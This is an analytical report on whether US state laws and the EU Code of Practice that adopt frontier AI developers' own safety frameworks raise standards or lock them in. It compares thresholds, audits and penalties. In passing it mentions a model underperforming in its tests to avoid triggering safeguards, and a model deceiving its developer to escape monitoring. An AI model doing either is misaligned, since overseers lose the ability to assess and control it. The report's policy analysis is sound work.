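# Do Laws That Adopt AI Developers' Own Safety Frameworks Raise Standards or Lock Them In?

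## What are developers' safety frameworks, and how did they become a matter of law?

A safety framework is a document in which a company that builds advanced AI models sets out how it will test them for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, and what it will do if it finds any. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. No American law required one until September 2025, when California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. New York's governor signed a very similar act in December 2025, and Illinois has since approved a related law. In the European Union, a 2025 Code of Practice makes a framework part of how developers can show that they comply with the AI Act.

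The American laws mostly let developers decide how safe a model must be. The developer writes the plan, and the state can penalise the developer for departing from it. Scholars of regulation call this management-based regulation. Its supporters expect it to pull the developers with the weakest protections (the laggards) towards those with the strongest (the leaders), which this report calls floor-raising. Its critics fear lock-in, where the law settles on practices the firms chose themselves, so that protection stays minimal or stricter rules become less likely.

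### What a framework contains

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) divides a framework into four parts, drawing on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In risk identification, the developer names the harms it will look for, usually biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, and works out how a model might cause them. Risk analysis covers how much risk the developer will accept and how it measures whether a model is approaching that limit. Risk treatment covers the safeguards, and governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

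A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards once testing shows that a model has reached it. Anthropic describes its original policy as a set of "if-then" commitments, such as bringing in stricter safeguards if a model could help someone make a dangerous weapon. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve developers' frameworks. It was published by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and that proposed the idea of such policies in 2023. All twelve include some safeguards on deployment, but only nine have capability thresholds, eight set conditions for halting development, and seven commit the developer to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing. This last commitment matters because a model that underperforms in its tests could reach a threshold without triggering the stronger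 safeguards.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, sets a threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it when it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, to make or obtain, and then use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage. A separate threshold covers the design of new agents that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

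Once a model crosses the line, safeguards apply to stop people from using it to do grave harm. The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, smaller AI models that screen what users ask and what the main model writes. In its October 2024 plans, Anthropic described classifiers that update their scores while the answer is still being written. They are backed by slower monitoring, in which a cheap model scans the traffic and passes anything suspicious to a more capable one, and by a procedure for retraining the filters when someone finds a jailbreak (wording that gets past them). Vetted users whose work is legitimate can obtain exemptions. Security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that encode its abilities, because a thief could use them to run the model without any filter. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a review by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic commits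 to maintaining protections of this standard whatever its competitors do.

The mechanism has operated at least once. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recounts that in February 2025 Anthropic saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need the stricter safeguards. The threshold, as worded then, also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic applied the safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. This precaution was somewhat stricter than the policy's condition that the safeguards apply if a model reaches the threshold.

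The same example shows how much the company decides for itself. Anthropic chose the words "significantly help" and designs the tests. Its chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement on whether its risk assessment is adequate, and its board approves changes to the policy. Other firms set different thresholds. METR's excerpts show that OpenAI measures the help a novice gets relative to the tools available in 2021, whereas Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. On a natural reading of Meta's test, a model that is no more dangerous than its rivals would never cross the threshold, however dangerous they all become.

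### Why developers may supply too few safeguards

Misuse safeguards cost money and can put off users. Classifiers take computing power, slow the product down and sometimes block a biologist's ordinary question. Anthropic listed the balance between security and usefulness among its open research problems, and designed its filters to keep delays short. The benefit goes mostly to people who are not the company's customers. If a filter prevents an attack with a pathogen, the people spared infection do not pay for the filter or learn that it worked. A firm that weighs only its own costs and revenue will therefore tend to do less than the public would want, and competition makes the problem worse.

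Anthropic gives a version of this argument as its reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others pressed on, it says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry and cannot promise alone. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance regimes, similarly argues that when one laboratory weakens its standards, the others face market incentives to do the same.

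Firms still have some incentive to invest in safety without a law. A company whose model helped to cause a disaster would face lawsuits and a ruined reputation, and Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers respond to public ratings when those ratings affect recruitment or relations with regulators. Twelve firms wrote frameworks although no American statute required them to. The undersupply of safety is therefore partial, and probably worst among firms with little reputation to protect.

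### From company policy to statute

Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework followed. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to evaluate their models for severe risks and put the necessary protections in place. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published detailed policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024).

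Four more companies signed later, and by December 2025 the number of published frameworks had risen from three to twelve. That left eight of the twenty signatories without one that METR counts. METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six that had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had issued a framework for AI that runs on its devices. A public pledge with no penalty led nine more firms to publish in about a year and a half, so a law deserves credit only for what it adds to that.

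A signatory that published a framework and then broke it faced no legal penalty under the commitments, and it could rewrite the document whenever it liked. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* rates the voluntary commitments as failing on accountability, partly because signatories could revise their frameworks unilaterally.

California's legislature had meanwhile tried a much stronger approach. Senate Bill 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener carried in 2024, also started from a safety plan written by the developer, but it added an external standard. According to a later analysis of SB 53 by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), developers would have had to prepare the plan before they began to train a model, keep the ability to shut the model down, and adopt reasonable safeguards subject to outside audit. The bill would have banned the release of any model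 that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee the industry. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), adds that some duties would have fallen on auditors and on the companies that supply computing power, and that the shutdown provision was among the most controversial.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. "Safety protocols must be adopted," he wrote in his veto message, and he called for clear and enforceable consequences for bad actors. But he objected that the bill did not rest on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their abilities were heading. He then asked the scholars Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes to lead a working group on the question.

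The group published its final report in June 2025. Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any bill, but they offered a principle, "trust but verify". They saw grounds for trust because developers know more about their models than anyone else does and many had already published safety frameworks. They wanted policy to give firms a reason to follow through on those frameworks. Verification was to come from outside assessors, protection for whistleblowers, and a system for reporting incidents. They used historical cases to explain why they thought disclosure alone would not be enough. From the 1960s to the 1980s, energy companies modelled global warming with fair accuracy while telling the public that the science was uncertain. Academic projections agreed with the companies' internal ones, but the companies did not fully share what they knew. Bommasani and colleagues argue that third-party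 risk assessment could have given policymakers the evidence for a better response.

SB 53 was meant to turn those recommendations into law. In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' plans. The committee proposed adding annual outside audits from 2030, but CSIS reports that legislators removed them before the final text, which instead only requires developers to disclose whether they use outside assessors. The final text kept whistleblower protection and incident reporting. New York followed with its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes as nearly identical in text, though with higher maximum penalties for repeat violations.

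### What would show floor-raising, and what would show lock-in

Lock-in covers three claims, each of which can be true or false separately. Claim (a) is that firms' practice freezes at its present level. Bommasani and colleagues compare this to the early internet, which was designed for a small, trusted community and kept its security flaws even after a worm infected 5 to 10 per cent of connected machines within a day in 1988. Claim (b) is that firms promise less because their promises now bind them. If a state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, every specific commitment exposes it to penalties, and a vague one is safer. Claim (c) is that legislators may treat what firms already do as enough and require nothing more.

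The table sets out what would count for and against each claim.

| Claim | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Floor-raising | Laggards that a law covers adopt safeguards the leaders already had, while similar firms outside the law do not | Laggards publish documents but leave their safeguards as they were, or uncovered firms improve just as fast |
| (a) Practice freezes | Thresholds and safeguards stay put while models grow more capable | Developers keep adding protections that no law demands |
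| (b) Firms promise less | Developers delete or blur specific commitments once a law binds them, or move them into documents the state cannot enforce | Specific commitments survive or multiply in the enforceable document |
| (c) Legislators stop | Stricter bills fail because opponents point to the existing law as sufficient, or a federal law fixes the same minimum and bars states from going further | Legislatures add audits, minimum standards or approval before release |

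Some of this evidence will be hard to interpret because frameworks are public and safeguards mostly are not, so any rise in minimum standards will show first in the written frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found a median framework score of 18 per cent, while a firm that adopted every leading practice among its peers would score 54 per cent. A law that lifts laggards should narrow that gap, but the scores measure written commitments, which a firm may not carry out. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of half a decade of research, reports that the prospect of regulatory scrutiny often leads companies to formalise what they do, but that compliance can become symbolic paperwork. Safeguards can also improve for reasons unrelated to law, because a model that grows more capable will cross its developer's existing thresholds and trigger protections that the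 developer promised years before.

Claim (b) is hard to test because firms softened their commitments before any American law bound them. In 2024 Anthropic found that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and its next policy lengthened the interval to six months. It had defensible reasons, mainly to avoid rushed tests, but the episode shows that a firm can loosen a commitment without the threat of legal enforcement. A weaker framework after 2025 is therefore evidence for claim (b) only if firms are softening their commitments faster than before, or are softening the ones that the law enforces. Checking this requires comparing more than one document per firm, since Anthropic keeps its voluntary policy separate from the frontier AI framework that SB 53 requires and meets the law's demands in separate compliance documents.

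Causation is least clear for claim (c). CSIS finds that the most demanding state bills failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. But Newsom vetoed SB 1047 a year before he signed SB 53, so the milder law cannot have stopped the stronger bill, and the same industry opposition could explain both the veto and SB 53's mildness. The tobacco history in the California report comes closer to what claim (c) needs. Cigarette makers lobbied for the one-line warning that American packs carried from 1966, fought a South Dakota proposal for a skull and crossbones, and benefited when weaker federal rules overrode stronger state efforts. Bommasani and colleagues caution that they do not attribute the tobacco companies' motives to AI developers, but a weak national rule that displaces stricter state ones would have the same effect whoever had asked for it.

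## What do the California, New York and Illinois laws require?

Of the three state laws, only California's SB 53 is in effect, as of January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) take effect on January 1, 2027, though the Illinois act's main duties start a year later. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), describes all three as using the same core template.

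How much these laws can raise the standards of lagging developers depends on whether they require action, such as testing a model before release, or only a description of what the developer does. Requiring a description can raise standards indirectly, because a thin document can embarrass a developer and the state can enforce published promises. But a state that can demand only a description has no ground for objecting that a safeguard is too weak.

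### Who has to comply

All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later training counts towards the total, so fine-tuning can push a model over the threshold, as the law firm Cooley points out in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The EU's AI Act uses a lower default threshold of 10^25.

Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. Companies that only host someone else's model or build applications on it are not, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Only large frontier developers, those whose revenue with affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must write a framework. The National Law Review (2026) estimates that the Illinois law, which uses the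 same two tests, covers only a handful of companies today.

Smaller frontier developers have far fewer duties. They must publish a short report with each new model, giving basic facts such as its release date, languages and intended uses. They must also report serious incidents, and they may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The main penalty section of each law applies only to large frontier developers, so smaller ones face no fine under it for breaking these rules.

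Trade groups argued that the revenue test would weaken the law as a way to raise standards, because a small company can build a dangerous model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a bill analysis from September 2025, reproduces their letter. In it, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed the bill unless it was amended, and quoted a warning by Bommasani and colleagues that tests based on a developer's size could miss key players such as the Chinese company DeepSeek. Legislators had instead raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million during drafting. As a result, a developer with $400 million in revenue and a model as capable as the leaders' must publish the languages the model supports, but not how it prevents people from using the model to make weapons.

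Only new legislation can change these definitions. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year from 2027, but the Legislature decides whether to adopt them.

The laws define catastrophic risk, so a developer's thresholds have to concern the kinds of harm that legislators chose. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or a serious crime, or evading the control of its developer or user.

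Under this wording, a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. On a plain reading, a gang that directed a model step by step through an attack on a power grid would fall outside the definition, but a terrorist who got step-by-step help with a pathogen would fall inside it. The wording also makes the laws stricter than some companies' own tests, because it excludes information that is publicly available in similar form only if the source is something other than an AI model of this kind. A rival's equally dangerous model could therefore count in Meta's favour under its "uniquely enable" test, but not under the statutory definition.

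### What SB 53 obliges a developer to do

Most of SB 53's requirements for developers are in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. It first requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The table lists each duty in the section and its type.

| Duty | Who owes it | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Write a framework that describes the developer's approach to ten matters | Large frontier developers | Description |
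| Publish it on the company's website | Large frontier developers | Description |
| Implement it | Large frontier developers | Substance, on the developer's own terms |
| Comply with it | Large frontier developers | Substance, on the developer's own terms |
| Review it at least once a year and update it as appropriate | Large frontier developers | Substance |
| Publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days | Large frontier developers | Description |
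| Publish a transparency report of seven basic facts with each new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers | Description |
| Add summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the part outside evaluators played and other steps taken under the framework | Large frontier developers | Description |
| Send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Description |
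| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management | All frontier developers | Description |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about compliance with the framework | Large frontier developers | Description |
| Describe and justify any redaction | All frontier developers | Description |
| Keep the unredacted text for five years | All frontier developers | Substance |

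By this count, the section imposes nine duties of description and four of substance. Merging "implement" with "comply with", or classing the bans on false statements separately, would leave the balance much the same. The duties of substance also require less than the label suggests. Two require the developer to carry out a document that it wrote itself, one requires it to review that document every year, and one requires it to keep files. Nothing in the section requires a particular test, threshold or safeguard against misuse.

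Four of the ten matters in the framework are central to risk management. The developer must describe its approach to defining and assessing capability thresholds, applying mitigations based on the results, reviewing the assessments and mitigations before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house, and using third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations. The other six are the adoption of national, international and industry standards; updates to the framework; the security of unreleased model weights; the response to critical safety incidents; internal governance; and the risks of internal use, including a model getting around its developer's oversight.

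The verb "approaches" gives developers wide discretion. Read literally, the text lets a company that never allows outsiders to test its models satisfy the third-party assessment item by explaining that it relies on its own staff. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also read the bill this way, saying that developers explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. The section encourages, but does not require, disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice.

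California limits this freedom somewhat by defining a frontier AI framework as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. A developer can be liable if it fails to publish a "compliant document", and a page saying that the company has no protocols would probably not qualify. Beyond that, the Attorney General has few standards for judging a framework.

Unlike the voluntary commitments of 2024, SB 53 legally requires developers to follow their own frameworks. If a developer's framework says it will run classifiers on any model that passes a stated threshold for biological weapons, releasing such a model without them now violates California law. In 2025 it would have embarrassed the developer. The duty to comply would add very little if the framework promised only to consider whatever mitigations seemed appropriate, because almost any conduct would fit those words.

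For the leading developers, SB 53 mostly gives existing practice legal force. In its letter supporting the bill, Anthropic described the requirements as formalising practices that it and many other developers already followed. It added that without SB 53, competition might push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. Preventing the leaders from cutting back would be a different benefit from raising standards at developers that lag behind.

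SB 53 lets a developer rewrite its framework at any time, which limits how well the law can prevent standards from slipping. No official has to approve the change, and the section does not bar changes that weaken protection. The developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it can change its rules before explaining why. The section does not make clear whether the old version, still on the website, binds the company in the meantime. A developer that weakens its framework must therefore explain the change publicly. That is more than the voluntary system required, but the quality of the explanation is again up to the developer.

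The transparency reports have the same weakness. A large frontier developer summarises the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, so a developer that promises few assessments in its framework can publish a short report. Developers can include the report in the system card or model card (the technical document that many companies already publish with a new model), so firms that write detailed cards have little extra work. The summaries about internal use go to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and gives the office in writing.

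The bans on false statements do not apply to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances, so a sincere but careless false statement is still unlawful. The exception covers only statements, so a developer that honestly and reasonably claimed to have followed its framework could escape liability for the claim and still owe a penalty for breaching the framework.

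Redactions can make misuse safeguards hard for outsiders to judge. Developers may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. These grounds are sensible, since a full description of a weapons filter would help people get around it, but they cover most of what an outsider would need to tell a strong filter from a weak one. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The section gives outsiders no right to see the unredacted text.

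### Penalties and incident reports

Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large frontier developer can be fined for failing to publish or send a compliant document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to comply with its own framework. The fine depends on the severity of the violation and can reach $1 million per violation. The maximum is about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large. Only the Attorney General can sue, so victims, competitors and campaign groups cannot enforce a framework through this provision.

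The list of failures that can bring a fine omits the yearly review and the rule about keeping unredacted text. A developer that skipped its review would seem to risk a fine only if its framework had promised a review. So the only substantive duties in the section that the fine enforces are those whose content the developer writes.

SB 53 also requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. The theft of a model's weights qualifies only if it results in death or bodily injury, and other misuse qualifies only once a catastrophic risk has caused harm. If a user tricked a model into giving working instructions for a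 nerve agent and the developer caught it before anyone was harmed, SB 53 would not require a report. Only one listed incident requires no injury: a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

California's whistleblower protections are fully substantive duties, because legislators wrote their content. A developer may not punish employees who work on catastrophic risks for reporting such a danger or a breach of the act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who reported a monthly update. Since California requires no audit, these employees may be the Attorney General's best source of evidence that a developer has departed from its framework.

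### What legislators cut from SB 53

Earlier drafts of the bill gave the state stronger enforcement powers. According to the September 2025 analysis, legislators narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. Among other changes, they removed the 2030 audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and replaced the Attorney General's power to issue regulations with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology.

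That last power would only have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer. This could have brought more laggards under the law, but could not have set a minimum standard of safety for them. The audits would have tested compliance with the bill. Neither would have let the state reject a framework as too weak. The larger loss had come a year earlier, when the veto of SB 1047 ended its proposed ban on unreasonably risky models. SB 1047's fines would also have been much larger, at up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 per cent for repeat offences. For a model at that bill's $100 million cost threshold, the first fine could have reached $10 million.

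Other amendments changed what the public can learn. They moved assessments of models that companies use internally from public documents to confidential summaries for the state. Legislators limited certain kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause actual harm, and added the good-faith exception. They also removed contractors' whistleblower protection, which the committee noted would leave outside testers and auditors without it. *California's SB 53*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a research and advocacy group, adds that the final law does not require frameworks and transparency reports to disclose testing in the way earlier proposals did.

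One argument for this result is that the technology moves too fast for detailed rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for that reason. This is a good argument against writing a particular classifier or test into a statute, but a much weaker one against audits or a general duty not to release an unreasonably dangerous model, since neither depends on current technology.

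### New York's RAISE Act

New York law briefly included a similar duty. The act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk ...". Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. This duty did not depend on anything the developer had written, so a court could have found a company in breach even if it had fully followed its own protocol.

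The original also required a yearly independent compliance audit, allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and protected whistleblowers, including contractors. It covered some models that used fewer than 10^26 operations if they were made by distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). Distillation is a cheap way for a smaller company to approach the leaders' abilities, so this clause could have covered trailing developers that a test based on computing power misses.

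Hochul signed the act on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. In her memorandum, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine. On March 27, 2026, she signed the replacement, which drops the ban on deployment, the audit, the whistleblower section and the distillation clause. It adopts California's definitions, list of ten matters, transparency reports, 30-day rule for changes and good-faith exception.

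According to the findings that open the New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the major developers had already made published frameworks an industry best practice, but not all developers were giving consistent and sufficient information. The findings show that the legislature hoped to raise the minimum standard for disclosure, but they do not extend that aim to safeguards.

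The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, treats the frameworks that California and New York require as identical. Both laws list the same ten matters, but the wording around them differs slightly. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" them, whereas New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A developer that does no outside testing could still describe its approach to such testing, but would find it harder to describe in detail how it handles it. The words "in detail" also give New York's Attorney General an argument that a vague document does not comply. It is unclear how much weight a court would give these few words, since most of the surrounding text is copied from California's law.

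In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already polices cybersecurity at the companies it oversees, will administer the act and can also issue regulations under it. Cooley notes that these may include additional reporting or publication requirements. The office could presumably define "in detail" or require developers to publish particular test results without new legislation. It could less easily order a developer to strengthen a filter, because the act contains no such duty.

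New York's remaining additions are mostly administrative. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, instead of California's 15 days. Large developers must file an ownership statement, renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. They also need the office's agreement to any alternative schedule for their internal-use summaries, whereas in California they can choose one themselves. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) sets the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and rules out private lawsuits under the act. The act applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

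### What the Illinois audits test

Illinois restored the audit requirement that California and New York had dropped. SB 315 passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 in May 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July. The law's framework provision copies California's, including the verb "approaches", and takes effect on January 1, 2028. Starting that day, a large frontier developer must also hire an independent third party every year to audit it. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this a significant new obligation with no counterpart in California or New York law.

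Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor examines "compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning the section that contains the duties on frameworks and transparency reports. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the audits as a shift towards independent verification, which is fair. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls them safety audits of frontier AI models, which is broader than the text supports.

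The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend better ways of ensuring compliance. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the company has put senior staff in charge and given them enough authority. The rest of the report covers the audit itself, such as its methods and any conflicts of interest. The auditor does not have to judge whether a threshold is too high or a safeguard too weak.

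In practice an auditor would take the framework as given. If it promised to test before release whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons, the auditor would check the dates of the tests, compare the results with the stated threshold and find out whether the promised classifiers were running. The developer could pass even if the threshold was so high that no model would ever reach it. Of the ten matters, the closest to a question of adequacy is the developer's approach to reviewing the "adequacy of mitigations" before deployment. An auditor can confirm that this review took place, but need not say whether it reached the right answer. Auditors are free to volunteer an opinion, and the act requires them to have experience with people who have technical expertise in frontier safety. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, which is a reason to expect little unrequested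 criticism.

The act does guard against the more obvious conflicts of interest. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on its findings. The developer must give the auditor all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the published documents, but it may require the auditor to view the material at its offices and may restrict note-taking. No other provision in the three laws requires a developer to show an outsider what it has redacted.

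The law's text requires the developer to publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it and to send the state that same copy, not the full report as the National Law Review's summary has it. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency can request access to the report, but that access is also subject to redactions.

Even so, the audit could change enforcement a lot. California's Attorney General has to learn of a breach from a whistleblower, a journalist or the developer's own documents. Illinois's Attorney General will receive an auditor's list of material deviations every year, and a developer that fails to comply with its own framework breaks the law there too. The maximum penalties match New York's, and a developer can also face them for not commissioning an audit. Like the fines, though, the audits mainly affect specific promises, such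 as a commitment to run a named test, because an auditor can do little to check a promise to act responsibly.

Two provisions of the Illinois act affect how long its model might last. The act reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state, so Chicago could not impose stricter rules. SB 53 similarly blocks local rules in California. Illinois also lets a developer satisfy the act by complying with a federal law that the state has designated as equivalent, provided that law requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. The corresponding federal-compliance provisions in California and New York cover only incident reporting.

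### The three laws side by side

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Who must have a framework | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with revenue over $500 million | Same tests, for models with a link to New York; some academic exemptions | Same tests as California |
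| Content of the framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" ten matters | Describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same ten | California's wording |
| Freedom to revise | Any time, with publication and a justification of material changes within 30 days | Same | Same |
| Outside checks | None compulsory; the developer discloses how far it used third parties | None compulsory; the Department of Financial Services can make rules | Yearly independent audit of compliance |
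| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The differences shown in the table may matter less in practice, because a large developer will probably operate in all three states. The National Law Review advises companies to build a single compliance framework that satisfies all three laws. That framework would have to meet the strictest requirement on each point, so the document that California enforces would include the detail that New York requires. Auditors under the Illinois law would examine the same document. If they found a material deviation, the developer would have to publish the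 finding, and California's Attorney General could read it.

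## How does the EU Code of Practice differ?

The state laws make a developer write a safety plan and keep to it, whereas European law requires developers to address the risks themselves. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which RGPD's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reprints, requires the companies behind the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through simulated attacks, and to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". They must also report serious incidents and, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack. A company could follow its own framework exactly and still break this law if the framework left a serious risk untreated.

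### How the Act, the Code and the AI Office fit together

Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops a model and puts it on the European market. A systemic risk is one that is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, can spread at scale, and significantly affects the EU market, either through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries such risk. That test does not depend on revenue, so the developer with $400 million in revenue that is exempt from California's framework duty would have the full set of duties in Europe.

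It is unclear how many companies the threshold of 10^25 operations will cover. In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wrote that they had assumed 5 to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models could pass that threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to raise it or find a better test. A low threshold brings more laggards under the law, but it also gives the regulator more companies to watch, many of them far from the frontier.

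Article 55 is a few lines long and does not name the tests or safeguards that would satisfy it. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) fills that gap with ten commitments on safety and security, each with detailed measures. Its two other chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to general-purpose models more widely.

Signing is voluntary, and the chapter's opening states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The Act attaches a presumption of compliance to harmonised European standards, which are separate from the Code, although the law firm UGGC Avocats, in *AI Act* (2025), describes signing as bringing that presumption. Signatories do get a recognised method and a regulator that knows what to look for.

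A provider that does not sign the Code must still meet every obligation in *Article 55*, which requires it to "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". According to UGGC Avocats, the Commission has promised stricter checks on companies that do not sign. These companies avoid the Code's specific deadlines and formats, but officials will probably still compare their methods with the Code. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code's safety chapter as a minimum standard of practice that may also shape expectations outside Europe.

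The AI Office, part of the European Commission, assesses both signatories and non-signatories. The EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

### What a signatory commits to

The first commitment is to adopt a "state-of-the-art" safety framework. It must set out the provider's criteria for acceptable risk, the safeguards it would need at each risk level, and who inside the company is responsible. It must also estimate when the provider expects to build a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached, and give the assumptions behind the estimate. No state law requires this estimate. The provider must approve the framework internally at least two weeks before putting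 the model on the market, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval.

The Code requires signatories to publish only a summary of the framework, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove sensitive commercial details from the summary. In California, by contrast, the public can read the redacted framework, but no official has to receive the full one.

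Each framework has to cover four risks, whatever the provider thinks of them:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of powerful decision-makers

The provider must also search for other risks, drawing on a longer list of examples that includes discrimination, threats to democratic processes and harm to the environment. The Code's wording on cyberattacks is broader than California's. It covers significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors, so it would include a human-directed attack on a power grid, which SB 53 seems to miss. The state laws' definition does not mention manipulation.

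For each of the four risks, the provider must define risk tiers, the Code's version of capability thresholds. Each tier must be measurable and describe what a model can do, and the provider must define at least one that its model has not yet reached. Meta's "uniquely enable" test might not meet these requirements, since it depends partly on what rival models can do.

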